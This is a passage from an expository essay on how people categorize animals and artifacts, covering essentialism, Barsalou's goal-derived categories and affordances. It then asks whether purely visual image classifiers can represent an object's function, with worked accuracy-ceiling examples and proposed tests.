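Mixed creatures tended to be rejected from both categories by some students. If a creature looked like a lobster but had a crab's innards and young, about 63% of answers accepted it as a crab and 22% as a lobster, averaged over all pairs. The total is 85%, so some students must have considered it neither. The total was 81% when only the offspring disagreed. It was 100% when only the innards disagreed, perhaps because one odd detail about a creature's eyes was not enough to make it seem a misfit. For artifacts the total was never reliably below 100%, and objects such as the converted church tended to qualify for both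 names.

Hampton and colleagues think that people expect animals to come in tight clusters with wide spaces between them, and so place a misfit in one of those spaces. The radiation story probably contributed, because it gave students an obvious reason to suspect that a strange creature belonged to no existing species. The artifact story instead described villagers who were good at finding new uses for things, and this difference may account for some of the gap between the animal and artifact results.

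### Purpose in place of a hidden cause

David Rose and Shaun Nichols accept that people believe in essences but dispute what people take them to be. They call the usual view Lockean, after John Locke, who distinguished gold's familiar qualities, such as its colour and weight, from the unknown inner constitution they depend on. They propose teleological essentialism instead, the view that people treat a creature's purpose as at least part of what makes it the kind it is. In experiments from 2019, people judged that a bee made to look like a spider was still a bee if it kept the purpose of making honey and pollinating flowers, but no longer a bee if it acquired the purpose of spinning webs to catch insects.

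In *Teleological essentialism across development*, Rose, Jaramillo and colleagues told stories to 40 children aged four to 12 at a museum in Phoenix. In each story, doctors operated on an animal and changed its looks, its purpose, both or neither, and the children said what it was afterwards. Changing its purpose multiplied the odds that a child would call it the same animal by 0.22, so odds of 4 to 1 would fall to slightly below even. Changing its looks multiplied the odds by 0.15. The difference between the two effects was too uncertain to say which was larger. The pandemic stopped the study before it reached the planned 60 children.

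It is hard to tell whether purpose itself explains the results. In these stories an animal's purpose is something it does, such as spinning webs, so a change of purpose is also a change of behaviour. Someone who believes in a hidden cause would take new behaviour as evidence of a new inner nature, as some of the Princeton students seem to have done. Neufeld has questioned more generally how much transformation stories can reveal. Rose and colleagues reply that these stories have been a main source of evidence for essentialism of any sort, so rejecting them would weaken the Lockean view as well.

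Rose and Nichols therefore used a different method in *Explanation by essence*. They asked 150 adults which features were most important in making, say, a bee a bee, and what explained why it had them. For animals, 79% of answers mentioned only a purpose and 1% only an underlying cause such as genes. For artifacts such as can openers and clocks, the figures were 79% and 0%. With eight animals drawn at random from a list of nouns, 67% of answers still gave only a purpose and 2% only a cause. For non-living substances and landforms, 25% of answers gave only a cause and 5% only a purpose. Lead had the highest share of causes, at 48%.

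The participants knew about genes. When asked why siblings differ, such as why some heron chicks in a brood have larger beaks than others, they gave only a cause in 62% of answers and only a purpose in 3%. When asked why species differ, such as why herons have larger beaks than robins, they gave only a purpose in 79% of answers and only a cause in 1%.

These experiments show that purposes come to mind first when people explain the features of a species. They are weaker evidence about what people think makes the species what it is. "Herons need larger beaks for eating fish" gives the purpose of a beak, and a person can think that beaks are for catching fish without thinking that herons are for anything. The same person can also believe that something inside herons makes them grow such beaks, since a beak can have both a purpose and an internal cause. Rose and Nichols consider the possibility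 that people were thinking of something other than the essence, but call it ad hoc because the essence is supposed to explain the features on the Lockean view. This is a good objection to the view that people explain every feature by the species' essence, but a Lockean need not hold that view.

### Causal laws without essences

Michael Strevens argued in 2000 that psychologists did not need to assume that people believe in essences. It is enough to assume that people believe causal laws, such as that something about being a raccoon causes a ringed tail. People need no opinion on whether that something is one hidden property that all raccoons share. On this account, a child who has heard about the operation can reason that the doctors produced the white stripe and that being a skunk did not cause it. The stripe is then no evidence that the animal is a skunk.

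This explains the answers of Keil's older children as well as essentialism does. The two accounts differ only in what they say people believe beyond the laws, and that difference is small, because Gelman, with her idea of a placeholder, also allows that people may know nothing specific about the essence. Gelman and Hirschfeld had already allowed in 1999 that people may think animals have the essential quality to different degrees. This removes one of the clearer ways to tell the accounts apart, which was whether people believe that a category has sharp boundaries.

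Substances seem the best place to look for an essence that people know, since schools teach that water is H2O. In 1994 Malt found that people's willingness to call a liquid water depended partly on whether they thought it contained H2O, but also on where it came from and what people used it for. Tea, for example, is nearly all H2O, but people don't call it water. Defenders of essentialism can reply that this is a fact about naming, and that people may still believe all water has something in common.

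In her review, Gelman defends a broad version of essentialism. She reports that studies consistently find essentialist beliefs about animals across the world, in communities where children have very different experiences. Beliefs about groups of people vary far more with culture. But she adds that researchers disagree on how many components essentialism has, and that a person can hold some of them without the others. First-graders who learn that a trait is inborn, for example, do not conclude that it cannot change. It is therefore risky to infer from one task, such as the raccoon's operation, that a child holds the rest of the essentialist view.

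More recently, *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* found that expertise is a further source of variation, since chemists and laypeople conceive of water differently. The paper argues that this flexibility is hard to reconcile with the idea that people attribute a fixed essence to natural kinds.

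## Categories made for a goal, and affordances

People also group things to serve a goal. Someone whose house is on fire may group the children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket as things to take along. This grouping doesn't depend on their looks, origins or inner natures, and people wouldn't normally put them in one category. A person on a diet may group butter, beer and doughnuts as things not to eat.

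In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) gave that name to categories that most people do not usually think of and that cut across the way features cluster in the world. A thing with feathers is much more likely to fly and build nests than to swim and have gills, so the category "bird" follows a cluster. The category "things to save from a fire" does not, because it includes dogs and stereos but not wolves, although a dog has far more in common with a wolf than with a stereo.

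A category made for a goal can become familiar with repeated use. A person who holds a garage sale every summer no longer has to work out what sort of thing to sell. Barsalou later used "goal-derived" for any category, new or familiar, that serves a goal and cuts across clusters of features. Some of these categories have their own word. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of "food", which covers apples, salmon and baked goods because of their role in eating.

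### Guessing the category and ranking its members

In one of Barsalou's experiments, 24 students saw sets of four items and tried to name a category that included all four. Some sets came from ordinary categories, such as apple, orange, banana and peach. Others came from ad hoc categories. One of these sets was moving to a remote part of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico and becoming a drunk in Detroit, all ways to escape being killed by the Mafia. Half the students first read a short story about someone with a relevant goal, which for this set was about a man who had double-crossed the Mafia in Las Vegas. The stories did not name the category.

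Judges then counted how many different ideas the students' labels for each set expressed. Barsalou measured agreement as

A = (number of labels + 1 − number of ideas) ÷ number of labels.

Agreement (A) is 1 if 12 students all have the same idea and 0.08 if they have 12 different ideas. For the ad hoc sets, agreement averaged 0.90 among students who had read the stories and 0.59 among those who had not, or about two ideas and about six in a group of 12. For the ordinary sets, agreement was lower with the stories (0.89) than without them (0.98), because students who had read about a character tended to write "John's favorite fruit" instead of "fruit".

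People often cannot tell what the members of an ad hoc category have in common until they know the goal. Once they know the category, they agree about which members are good examples. In one experiment, students rated or ranked items from nine ad hoc categories, such as things that can float, and nine ordinary ones, such as fruit. The average correlation between two students' judgments was 0.56 for the ad hoc categories and 0.50 for the ordinary ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

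The two sorts of category differed more in how easily examples came to mind. Twenty students each wrote down the first four examples they thought of, which gave 80 answers per category. Ad hoc categories, such as things for a conqueror to plunder, produced an average of 37 different answers, while ordinary ones, such as fruit, produced 20. Items that students mentioned more often also tended to rank as more typical, but the correlation was 0.90 for ordinary categories and only 0.65 for ad hoc ones.

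### Ideals instead of averages

Rosch and Mervis explained an item's typicality by the properties it shares with other members of its category. Barsalou found that this explanation fails for goal-derived categories. In two early studies, an item's resemblance to the other members had no relation to its typicality. In 1985 he reported that items were instead more typical the closer they came to an ideal, the feature that would best serve the goal. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories.

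Suppose a dieter's list contains four foods with 15, 50, 60 and 165 calories per 100 grams. The average is 72.5, so if typicality meant closeness to the average, the 60-calorie food would be the best example, and the 50-calorie food would be a better one than the 15-calorie food. If typicality means closeness to the ideal of zero calories, the 15-calorie food is the best example. Hardly any food has zero calories, but an ideal can determine the ranking even if no member reaches it. For things not to eat on a diet, typicality rises with calories. For things to save from a fire, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it depends on how valuable and irreplaceable they are.

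In Barsalou's 1983 account of this result, people still compare an item with a stored or constructed standard, but the standard for a diet food contains only the properties that bear on losing weight. Colour, shape and origin don't affect the comparison. Goal-derived categories therefore work much as prototype theory describes, although the prototype may be a food that nobody has ever eaten.

A category with a strict condition for membership can still have better and worse examples. A basketball and a sailboat both float, but the sailboat is a better example of a floating thing because basketballs are usually on land. Milk and coffee both have a smell, but coffee is a better example of a thing with a smell because its smell is stronger.

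Ideals also affect ordinary categories. How typical people find a vegetable depends partly on how nutritious it is, as well as on how much it resembles other vegetables. People also find a thing more typical of a goal-derived category the more often they have encountered it in that role.

### One chair in many categories

A chair is a piece of furniture, but it can also be emergency firewood, a doorstop, something to stand on, a gift, or an object that fits in the trunk of a car. Barsalou remarks that it would be very distracting if people thought of all these categories whenever they saw a chair. His naming experiment suggests that people think of them when a goal makes them relevant.

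He later proposed that people construct such categories by filling in parts of a plan. A plan for a holiday, for example, needs a destination. Someone in Glasgow may require that a train goes there and prefer few changes, which leaves a category containing Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris. To find members of an unfamiliar category, people can search a familiar one and test each result. Someone who wants to watch the sunset from a restaurant can go through the restaurants they know and check which have large windows facing west.

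A person can make a new category from any property or combination of properties, such as things that are flammable and near a heat source. With 20 yes-or-no properties, the number of ways to require one or more of them is

2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575.

An object with 20 properties belongs to every category defined by some combination of them. Most of these categories would be useless, and some would have the same members, but people's goals can depend on far more than 20 properties. An image classifier with a fixed list of a thousand labels can include a few popular goal-derived categories, and researchers have trained an image model on some, but no list can include them all in advance.

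### Passing descriptions or ordinary concepts?

One objection is that the category of things to save from a fire is a description rather than a concept. On this view, a person puts it together from concepts they already have, such as "house" and "fire", and then forgets it.

Barsalou's memory experiment gives the objection some support. Thirty-six students studied 48 words in 12 groups of four. A third of them saw ordinary categories with a heading for each group, a third saw ad hoc categories with headings, and a third saw unrelated words with a row of Xs in place of each heading. Students who saw ordinary categories later recalled at least one word from an average of 9.42 of the 12 groups, compared with 7.33 for both ad hoc categories and unrelated words. The ad hoc headings still had some use, because students who recalled anything from an ad hoc group recalled an average of 2.72 of its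 four words, compared with 2.15 for unrelated groups.

People consistently rank the members of ad hoc categories from better to worse examples, but this may not show that they had the concepts beforehand. People also think some triangles are better triangles than others, and Barsalou attributes the rankings to a general process of comparison that works on any category. If he is right, a person can rank the members of a category they heard of a minute ago.

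People form ad hoc categories for a particular goal, such as deciding what to carry out of a burning house. With practice, these can become established concepts. Brian Ross and Barsalou gave people lists of words and then unexpectedly asked how many members of each category the lists had contained. People can usually estimate this well for categories such as fruit. At first they could not do it for ad hoc categories, but after a week of working with those categories they did as well as with ordinary ones. A person can use an ad hoc category from the first day, and whether to call it a concept at that point depends mostly on whether the word implies long-term storage.

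In 2015, Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan argued that all concepts are ad hoc. Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026), in *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity*, explain that on this view people assemble even the concept of a bird differently when they think about pets, flying animals or dietary restrictions. They also describe a recent experiment by Casasanto and colleagues on judgments of time. English speakers, who talk of a "long" night, overestimated how long a line had been growing when it grew longer. Greek speakers, who talk of a "big" night, overestimated how long a container had been filling when it became fuller. After brief training in Greek-style metaphors, English speakers made the same error as the Greek speakers.

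The training shows that a concept can change quickly. But the difference between untrained Greek and English speakers persisted when a verbal task kept them from putting the problem into words, which suggests that years of speaking a language also have a lasting effect. Barsalou's naming results also suggest both stability and change, since nearly every student thought of "fruit" without a story, and those who read a story adapted it to "John's favorite fruit".

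*Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework* (Hernández-Conde, 2017) proposes two notions of a concept, corresponding to two stages in its life. This allows for both a fairly stable store of knowledge and a version that a person builds from it for the occasion. Barsalou had argued in the 1980s that people represent a concept differently on different occasions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on ad hoc categories usefully treats this variation as separate from grouping dissimilar things to serve a goal. A person's idea of a bird may vary from day to day, but robins and hawks still share wings, feathers and beaks. Children and stereos, which a person might group as things to save from a fire, share no such features.

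### Affordances and the actor's body

Some of a chair's categories depend on who is using it. A light wooden chair is something to stand on for a child, but perhaps not for a heavy adult. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what the environment offers an animal. An object's affordances can include actions that nobody made it for, as with the mug that can trap a spider. Gibson thought that people and animals perceive affordances, rather than merely working them out after recognizing an object.

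In 1984 Warren, in *Perceiving affordances*, tested this idea with stairs. In three experiments he varied the height of the steps, known as the riser height, relative to people's leg length. He found that he could predict the boundary between stairs that looked climbable and stairs that did not from a mechanical model of the body. Tall and short people put the boundary at different heights in inches, but at the same proportion of their own leg length. Snapp-Childs and Bingham (2009) give the critical value as

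riser height ÷ leg length = 0.88.

According to the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center's *Climbability*, Warren calculated leg length by subtracting sitting height from standing height. At his ratio of maximum step height to leg length, about 0.88, someone with 95-centimetre legs can climb a step of up to about 84 centimetres, and someone with 80-centimetre legs a step of up to about 70. Only the first could climb a 75-centimetre step. Warren also found that the riser height people preferred by eye was the one he predicted would take the least energy to climb.

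The ratio is a good summary for healthy young adults, but for older people researchers have had to add leg strength and flexibility to the model. Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that studies define the boundary of an affordance very differently, which makes the results hard to compare. Some researchers look for the narrowest doorway a person can get through, while others look for the highest barrier that makes people duck. Ducking is partly a choice, and a cautious person may duck when there is room to spare.

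Affordances and goal-derived categories overlap but differ. A person can step onto a low wall whether or not they have a reason to, so the affordance exists without a goal. Things to save from a fire have to be movable, which is an affordance, but a heavy album of family photographs is a better example of the category than a light umbrella because it matters more to the family.

### Why an affordance is not a function

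A flat rock beside a path affords sitting to an adult hiker, but it is not a chair. Nobody made it for sitting, and perhaps nobody has ever sat on it. If hikers rest on it every day, it gains a current function as a seat, but most people would probably still call it a rock.

An antique chair locked behind glass in a museum is the opposite case. Its maker meant people to sit on it, and everyone calls it a chair, but a visitor can't sit on it. Whether it still affords sitting to the visitor depends on whether the affordance belongs to the chair alone or to the visitor's situation. Gibson was concerned with what an actor can do in their surroundings, and on that reading the lock removes the affordance for the visitor but not for a curator with a key. The chair's intended function is the same for both of them.

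Steps show the same difference between function and affordance. Suppose a step at the edge of a stage is 45 centimetres high. For an adult with legs 85 centimetres long, the ratio of riser height to leg length is 0.53, well within Warren's limit. For a toddler with legs 35 centimetres long it is 1.29, so the toddler would have to crawl up or ask for help. The step has the same function for both, because the builder put it there for climbing.

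People can also know an object's function and miss its affordances, as in functional fixedness. Evangelia Chrysikou reported in 2006 that training people to form goal-derived categories improved their problem solving. A shoe, the example in her paper's title, is made for walking but affords hammering to anyone who can grip it and swing it hard enough. A shoe that has lost its sole may still work as a hammer when it is no longer good for walking.

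## What a picture can reveal about function

If what an artifact is depends partly on its use and its maker's intention, a program that receives only pictures seems to lack information it needs. This suggests an argument that purely visual classifiers cannot represent functional categories:

1. Whether a thing belongs to a functional category depends on facts other than its appearance.
2. A purely visual classifier receives only appearances.
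3. So the classifier can at best follow visible features that usually go with the function.
4. Following such features is not representing the function.

The naming experiments support the claim that membership depends on more than appearance. In the church and gallery experiment by Hampton and colleagues, for instance, students rejected most objects that had only the right look. But an object's appearance can still reveal other facts about it. Whether something is a colander depends on whether water drains through it, and the holes that let water through are visible.

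A classifier judging a new picture receives only information about appearance. Its training can give it a little more if the labels reflect what people do with the objects, as when beanbags are labelled "chair". A photograph can also show a lot, including a person using the object, the room around it, a crack in its side or a printed warning.

An image classifier has to give the same answer for two objects that produce exactly the same image. How much this limit matters depends on how often objects of different kinds look the same, and on what distinguishes them when they do.

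### Where the deciding fact lies

| Where the deciding fact lies | Example | What a photograph shows |
|---|---|---|
| Visible form | A colander, as opposed to a mixing bowl | The holes |
| Visible use | A mug that now serves as a pencil holder | The pencils in the mug |
| Hidden mechanism | A realistic toy gun, as opposed to a pistol | The outside, which may be the same |
| History | The tower at Collioure, built as a lighthouse | A bell tower with a cupola |
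| Ancestry | Two species of mountain kingsnake in Arizona | Nearly the same stripes on both |
| Convention | A perfect counterfeit of a coin | The design, but not who issued the coin |
| The actor | A step that an adult can climb and a toddler cannot | The step, but not who wants to climb it |
| The goal | A book that someone needs as a shield | A flat, stiff object, but not the need |

The mechanism that makes a pistol fire is inside it, so an ordinary photograph may not show whether a gun is real or a toy. A bright tip or a maker's mark can identify a toy, but someone can paint over these. An X-ray would show whether the gun has a working mechanism.

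No picture can expose a perfect counterfeit. A forger who stole the mint's dies and used the same metal could strike a coin physically identical to a genuine one. It would still be counterfeit, because a coin is genuine only if the legally recognized authority issued it. Most counterfeits are less exact, so many can be detected from pictures.

How much a photograph of the Collioure tower reveals about its function depends on whether a person judges function by current use or by the builders' purpose. A photograph that shows the bells provides most of what they need to judge current use, but to judge the builders' purpose they have to know that the tower marked the entrance to a port that later declined.

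The photographs of the step and the book leave out a fact about a person. *Representation of goal-modulated navigational affordances in the human brain* (Yu and Park, 2025) gives the example of two commuters at the same intersection who see the same paths but have different goals. *Perceptual Taxonomy* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who needs protection, looks around and picks a book because it is flat, rigid and easy to carry. Anyone who states the goal in words can get a useful answer from the same photograph. A purely visual classifier can't take those words as input, so it has to answer as if everyone had the usual body and goal.

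### Species that look alike

Biologists call species cryptic if they look nearly identical but have evolved separately. Chadwick (2026) reports in *Study finds Earth may have twice as many vertebrate species* that Yinpeng Zhang and John Wiens combined the results of more than 300 studies of vertebrates. They estimated that each species biologists recognize by its looks is on average really about two species. Arizona's mountain kingsnakes all have red, black and yellow-white stripes, but in 2011 molecular data showed that the northern and southern populations were distinct.

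When the adults of different species look alike, other evidence can separate them. According to *Toward scalable species descriptions for dark taxa*, researchers used DNA, host preferences and larval traits to show that a supposed single species of skipper butterfly was ten species living in the same area. A photograph of a caterpillar on its food plant might therefore reveal more than a photograph of the adult.

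Some kinds of image may show differences between species that people cannot see by eye. Entomologists cannot tell three malaria mosquitoes, *Anopheles gambiae*, *An. arabiensis* and *An. coluzzii*, apart by their bodies. In *Deep learning and wing interferential patterns identify Anopheles species*, Cannet, Simon-Chane and colleagues (2023) mounted the insects' wings on slides and lit them at a fixed angle, which brings out coloured patterns in the thin membrane. A neural network trained on the photographs identified the three species with 100%, 100% and 88% accuracy. These figures may be too high, because there were only 211 pictures of these species and all the mosquitoes came from laboratory colonies, which the network could have learned to recognize instead of the species.

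Machines can also do better than people on species that are hard to tell apart without such special pictures. In *Automated real-time surveillance of Bithynia snails using a comparative YOLO based approach*, five experts identified look-alike snails correctly 48.3% of the time on average, while the best network reached 68.8%. Accuracy alone cannot show whether the network's errors occurred because the pictures lacked the information or because the network failed to find it.

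*InfoTaxa* (2026) estimates what pictures leave out, using a large collection of specimens with both photographs and DNA. A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Before any evidence, the uncertainty about a specimen's species was 11.80 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 3,570 equally likely species (2^11.8). A simple program that read the embeddings of the photographs reduced this uncertainty by 9.64 bits, leaving 2.16 bits, equivalent to a choice among four or five species. A similar program that read the DNA removed 11.65 bits, leaving almost no uncertainty.

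The gap between 9.64 and 11.65 bits doesn't measure only what the photographs lack. Another image network, trained on pictures paired with DNA from the same collection, yielded 10.54 bits, so the pictures probably contained some of the information the first network missed.

Researchers can also add facts that the picture lacks. *CrypticBio* (2025) is a collection of 166 million images of 67,000 species that volunteers on iNaturalist tend to confuse, and it includes the place and date of the observations. Knowing where in Arizona someone photographed a kingsnake would help a great deal in identifying it. In *Speeding up taxonomy in the digital age*, Vetter, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) combined shell images of a group of Balkan freshwater snails with other kinds of data, as taxonomists do. Classifiers that use such data are no longer purely visual, and the added information makes them more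 accurate, just as a collector's label helps a taxonomist identify a specimen.

### The highest possible accuracy

The limit that look-alikes impose on a classifier has an exact form. Let P(label | image) be the proportion of things producing a given image that truly have a given label. A classifier that answers with a label is right with that probability, so it does best by always choosing the most probable label. Over a whole collection of images,

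best accuracy = average over images of the largest P(label | image).

Suppose 90% of the images in a collection are clear, so that the largest probability is 1. The other 10% show vessels like the one in Matan and Carey's story, which could be a watering can or a teapot. Of the vessels that look like this, 80% are watering cans and 20% are teapots. The best accuracy is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98.

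No classifier can be expected to do better than 98% on such images, regardless of its size or how many pictures it trains on. The same limit applies to people who see the same images. Anyone who consistently exceeds it must have other information, perhaps from seeing someone pour tea from one of the vessels.

A classifier reaches the ceiling only if it always chooses "watering can" for the ambiguous vessels. If it instead chose at random, picking "watering can" 80% of the time and "teapot" 20% of the time, it would be right on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them, for an overall accuracy of 96.8%.

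The ceiling applies to a particular collection of images, not to the category as a whole. If half the images were ambiguous, it would fall to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%. A second photograph of each vessel could raise it, for instance by showing tea stains inside the spout.

The accuracy ceiling can also be high when a picture reveals nothing about the fact that decides the category. Suppose one coin in a thousand is a perfect counterfeit. A classifier that calls every coin genuine never finds a counterfeit, but it is right 99.9% of the time, which is the best possible accuracy.

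The best possible score also depends on where the labels come from. If they record what the makers intended, a classifier can score at most 98% on the vessels. If people labeled the vessels from photographs, they may have called every ambiguous one a watering can. A classifier that did the same could score 100%, although a fifth of the ambiguous vessels were made as teapots. A perfect score on such labels shows that the classifier names things as people do by sight, but not whether the classifier or the people are right about what the makers intended.

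### Seeing what people do in a place

Some of the visible features a classifier can learn from make an object's function possible, while others only accompany it. A colander drains because it has holes, and it would drain as well in a garden as on the kitchen counter where it often stands. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020) argues that function and affordance are more constant across objects and scenes than shape and appearance. If so, a classifier trained on varied enough examples has something stable to learn, since colanders differ in colour, material and background but all have holes.

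A study of photographs of places provides evidence that people pick up function by sight. For *Visual scenes are categorized by function* (2016), Michelle Greene and colleagues collected 5 million judgments of whether scenes belonged to the same category. They used these judgments to work out how far apart people placed the two categories in each of about 48,000 pairs, drawn from 311 categories. They then tested which descriptions of the scenes best predicted these distances. The descriptions included the actions people said they could do in a place, the objects in it, and features from a neural network.

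The list of actions predicted the distances best. Of the variation that these three descriptions explained together, the actions alone accounted for 45.2%, the network features alone for 7.1% and the objects alone for 0.3%. More than one description could explain the rest.

That overlap is a problem, because a place's looks, objects and uses usually go together. A beach is open and sandy, and people swim there. For *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018) therefore picked 30 categories for which descriptions of looks, objects and uses agreed as little as possible. Twenty people arranged pictures of these places by similarity, dragging them into a circle on a screen, without being told what sort of similarity to use.

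The three descriptions together explained about half of the variation in the arrangements. Of that half, the actions alone accounted for 37.6%, the network features alone for 29.0% and the objects alone for 1.4%. The list of actions was the best predictor for 12 of the 20 people, but its average correlation with the arrangements (0.29) was not reliably higher than that of the network features (0.26). The network features had a larger share than in the 2016 study because of the choice of categories. When Groen and colleagues reanalysed the older judgments for the same 30 categories, the shares were almost the same.

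People in these experiments saw only pictures, but their judgments followed what one can do in a place more closely than what objects it contains. They could judge this way because they already knew what people do in kitchens and on beaches. A viewer limited to pictures can therefore still see function by combining them with such knowledge. Features from AlexNet, an early network trained to name objects, lacked much of what the actions predicted about people's judgments.

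The studies do not show that function is an alternative to visible features. *Category systems for real-world scenes* points out that an affordance requires an object to act on or a space to act in, so a viewer must first identify that object or space in the picture. It also notes that Greene's 311 categories were finely divided, whereas researchers had developed some of the rival models to separate as few as eight broad ones. Function may therefore matter more for telling a restaurant kitchen from a home kitchen than for telling a kitchen from a forest.

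The task is also easier with typical photographs than with unusual ones. A kitchen showroom has stoves and fridges, but people go there to shop, not to cook. *The role of anchor objects in scene function understanding* (Müller Karoza, Wiesmann and Võ, 2025) uses this example to explain why context matters as well as objects. A viewer can notice that there are several stoves and no ingredients. Cropping the photograph to one stove would remove that evidence.

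### Ways to move through a scene

Later work concerned a narrower kind of function, the ways a person can move through a place. Bartnik and Groen (2023), in *Humans and CNNs see differently*, collected 231 photographs of indoor, natural and built environments. About 22 people judged each photograph for each of five features: which of six actions the place allows (walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating or climbing), its objects, its materials, its overall properties and its category.

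The other four sets of ratings correlated with one another at 0.61 on average, but with the movement ratings at only 0.30. Knowing what a place contains and what kind of place it is therefore gives only a rough idea of how people think they can move through it. Features from three networks trained to classify scenes also matched the movement ratings much less closely than they matched the other ratings.

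In *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (2025), Clemens Bartnik, Iris Groen and colleagues tested networks trained on objects, scenes and a range of other visual tasks. The networks fitted people's judgments of possible movements less well than their judgments of objects. Training the networks directly on movement labels, or using language embeddings about actions, improved the fit, but none fully matched people's answers. Brain scans showed that visual areas specialized for scenes responded to the possible movements independently of objects, materials and scene category, whatever task the participants were doing.

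Those scans conflict with Groen's earlier results. In 2018, the list of actions uniquely accounted for only 0.3% of the explained variation in activity in one of these brain areas, while the network features accounted for 71.1%. Bartnik and Groen suggest that the results differ because the studies sampled different actions and environments and defined affordances differently. Swimming and climbing depend directly on water and slope, whereas the earlier list covered a very broad set of activities, and what people do in an office depends on much more than its layout.

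In the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), Groen attributes the models' shortfall to their lack of experience in a physical world. The results don't establish that, because training on the right labels narrowed the gap without giving the networks any physical experience. The comparison also included GPT-4, which newer systems have since overtaken. The photographs contained enough information for people to judge them, so any classifier that falls short of their answers lacks knowledge or suitable features rather than image detail.

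### Four tests for representing a function

A classifier that follows features may or may not represent a function, depending on what representing requires. Requiring a definition in words would be too strict, since two-year-olds who choose tools by function could not give one. Requiring only correct labels would be too lenient, because looks and use nearly always suggest the same label. A reasonable middle standard is that something in the system follows what things do, even when this comes apart from how such things usually look. There are four tests of this:

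- Grouping across looks: the system treats things that do the same job as alike even if they look different.
- Response to decisive changes: its answer changes when a small visible change destroys the function, and stays the same when a large change leaves the function intact.
- Transfer: it copes with objects and functions that were not part of its training.
- Reporting doubt: it gives an uncertain answer when the image does not decide the matter.

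Bottle openers can be used to test whether a system groups objects that look different but share a function. One opener is a flat steel bar on a key ring, and another is a cast-iron bracket on a wall. A door key looks much more like the bar than the bracket does. A system passes if it represents the bar as more similar to the bracket than to the key. A classifier could pass by learning two unrelated appearances for the label "bottle opener", so the test is most informative when the training labels did not already group the two openers.

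The right grouping also depends on the task. Lai, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2021), in *The Functional Correspondence Problem*, had people mark the points that matter for ten tasks on photographs of 2,000 objects. A frying pan, for example, can scoop with its rim and pound with its bottom. A single set of distances would have to put the pan close to both a spoon, which can also scoop, and a hammer, which can also pound. That would put the spoon fairly close to the hammer, although they share neither job. A system that represents several functions needs a way to compare objects by one function at a time.

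Sawing four rungs out of the middle of a wooden ladder changes only a small part of its photograph but makes the ladder useless for climbing. Painting the ladder pink and hanging flowers from its sides changes most of the picture but leaves it climbable. To test whether a classifier can tell the difference, the question has to be whether someone could climb the ladder. People keep using the names of broken objects, so a classifier that calls the damaged ladder a ladder has named it correctly.

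Müller Karoza and colleagues ran a version of this test on people, using computer-generated rooms. For the action "sleeping", they removed the bed, the wardrobe or a bookshelf from a bedroom, and participants said whether the action matched the room. Responses were less accurate and slower when the missing object was the one the action needed, taking 312 milliseconds on average, against 285 and 288 when it was another object. Removing a large piece of furniture unrelated to the action impaired responses no more than removing a minor item.

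In a second experiment, participants saw a room and then decided whether a string of letters was a word. They recognized a word for an action more slowly after a room that lacked an object needed for that action than after a room that lacked a different object. They were not reliably faster after the room without the needed object than after a room of entirely the wrong kind. People's sense of what a room is for thus depends heavily on particular objects, and an image model that passes the test should likewise be affected more by the removal of those objects than by the removal of others.

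A classifier may need to transfer what it has learned to new objects or to new functions. For one trained on wooden and metal chairs, an inflatable chair is a new object. Stopping a thrown ball is a new function, which a book can serve when used as a shield. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot pick out the things in a living room that could stop the ball, but experimenters can keep its features unchanged and train a new last layer on labelled examples. If ten examples are enough to sort unfamiliar objects correctly, the features already carried much of the relevant information. If it takes ten thousand, the system is mostly learning the function from scratch.

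A system that passes a test on one new function may fail a test on the next, and adults fail such tests too. Someone with functional fixedness who can't see that a box could serve as a step still knows what steps are for. Failing a test is therefore evidence only that the system doesn't grasp that particular use.

The ambiguous vessels can serve as an example of reporting doubt. A good answer is "watering can 80%, teapot 20%". The usual logarithmic training penalty encourages this. If a classifier gives "watering can" a probability of q, its average penalty on these vessels is

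−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.8, where it is 0.50. At q = 0.99 it is 0.93. Overconfidence is thus costly in training, as long as the labels record the true mixture. If the labellers called all the vessels watering cans, the penalty would push q towards 1 and train the doubt away.

Probabilities also don't show why a classifier is uncertain. It may give 50% to "pistol" because the photograph is blurred, in which case a sharper one would help. But it may give the same probability to a sharp photograph of a realistic toy, and then someone has to pick up the object to find out what it is. A system would be more useful if it indicated which fact is missing, but a list of labels with probabilities doesn't include that information.

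### The objection that this is only behaviour

A critic can object that all four tests examine a system's behavior, whereas representing a function depends on its internal processing. A program could answer every question by looking up the picture in an enormous catalogue of stored answers. It would group bottle openers correctly and express uncertainty in the right cases without representing anything about opening bottles.

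The catalogue in this example would fail the transfer test, because it has no entry for an object that its makers never imagined. A critic could still object that even a system that generalizes well might merely have found better features. But much of the evidence about children has the same weakness. Psychologists infer whether an infant has grasped a function by watching which toy the infant hands over. They treat this behaviour as useful evidence, and check whether a simpler explanation, such as a preference for matching shapes, would predict the same choices. The four tests do the same for image models, since each rules out a simpler way of getting the right answer.

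Bartnik, Groen and colleagues also looked inside networks they had trained on actions. The networks gave answers somewhat like people's, but Groen reports that their internal calculations did not match the patterns in people's brains. Similar answers can therefore come from different processes, and the networks may still represent what a place allows, but in a different way from the brain.

*Dark, Beyond Deep* sets a more demanding standard, that understanding how an object can be used requires understanding what change would result from interacting with it. By this standard, a system that represents buckets as things for carrying water should be able to predict that water will run out of a bucket with a hole. A classifier that passed all four tests might still be unable to predict this, and it could not express the prediction anyway because it only outputs a label from a list.

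## What image classifiers learn from category labels

The standard purely visual classifier is a network trained to give each photograph one of 1,000 labels from ImageNet, a collection that Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009. Its categories come from WordNet, a database of English that groups words by meaning and arranges the nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. ImageNet's builders searched the web for pictures of each noun and paid people online to check the pictures against its definition.

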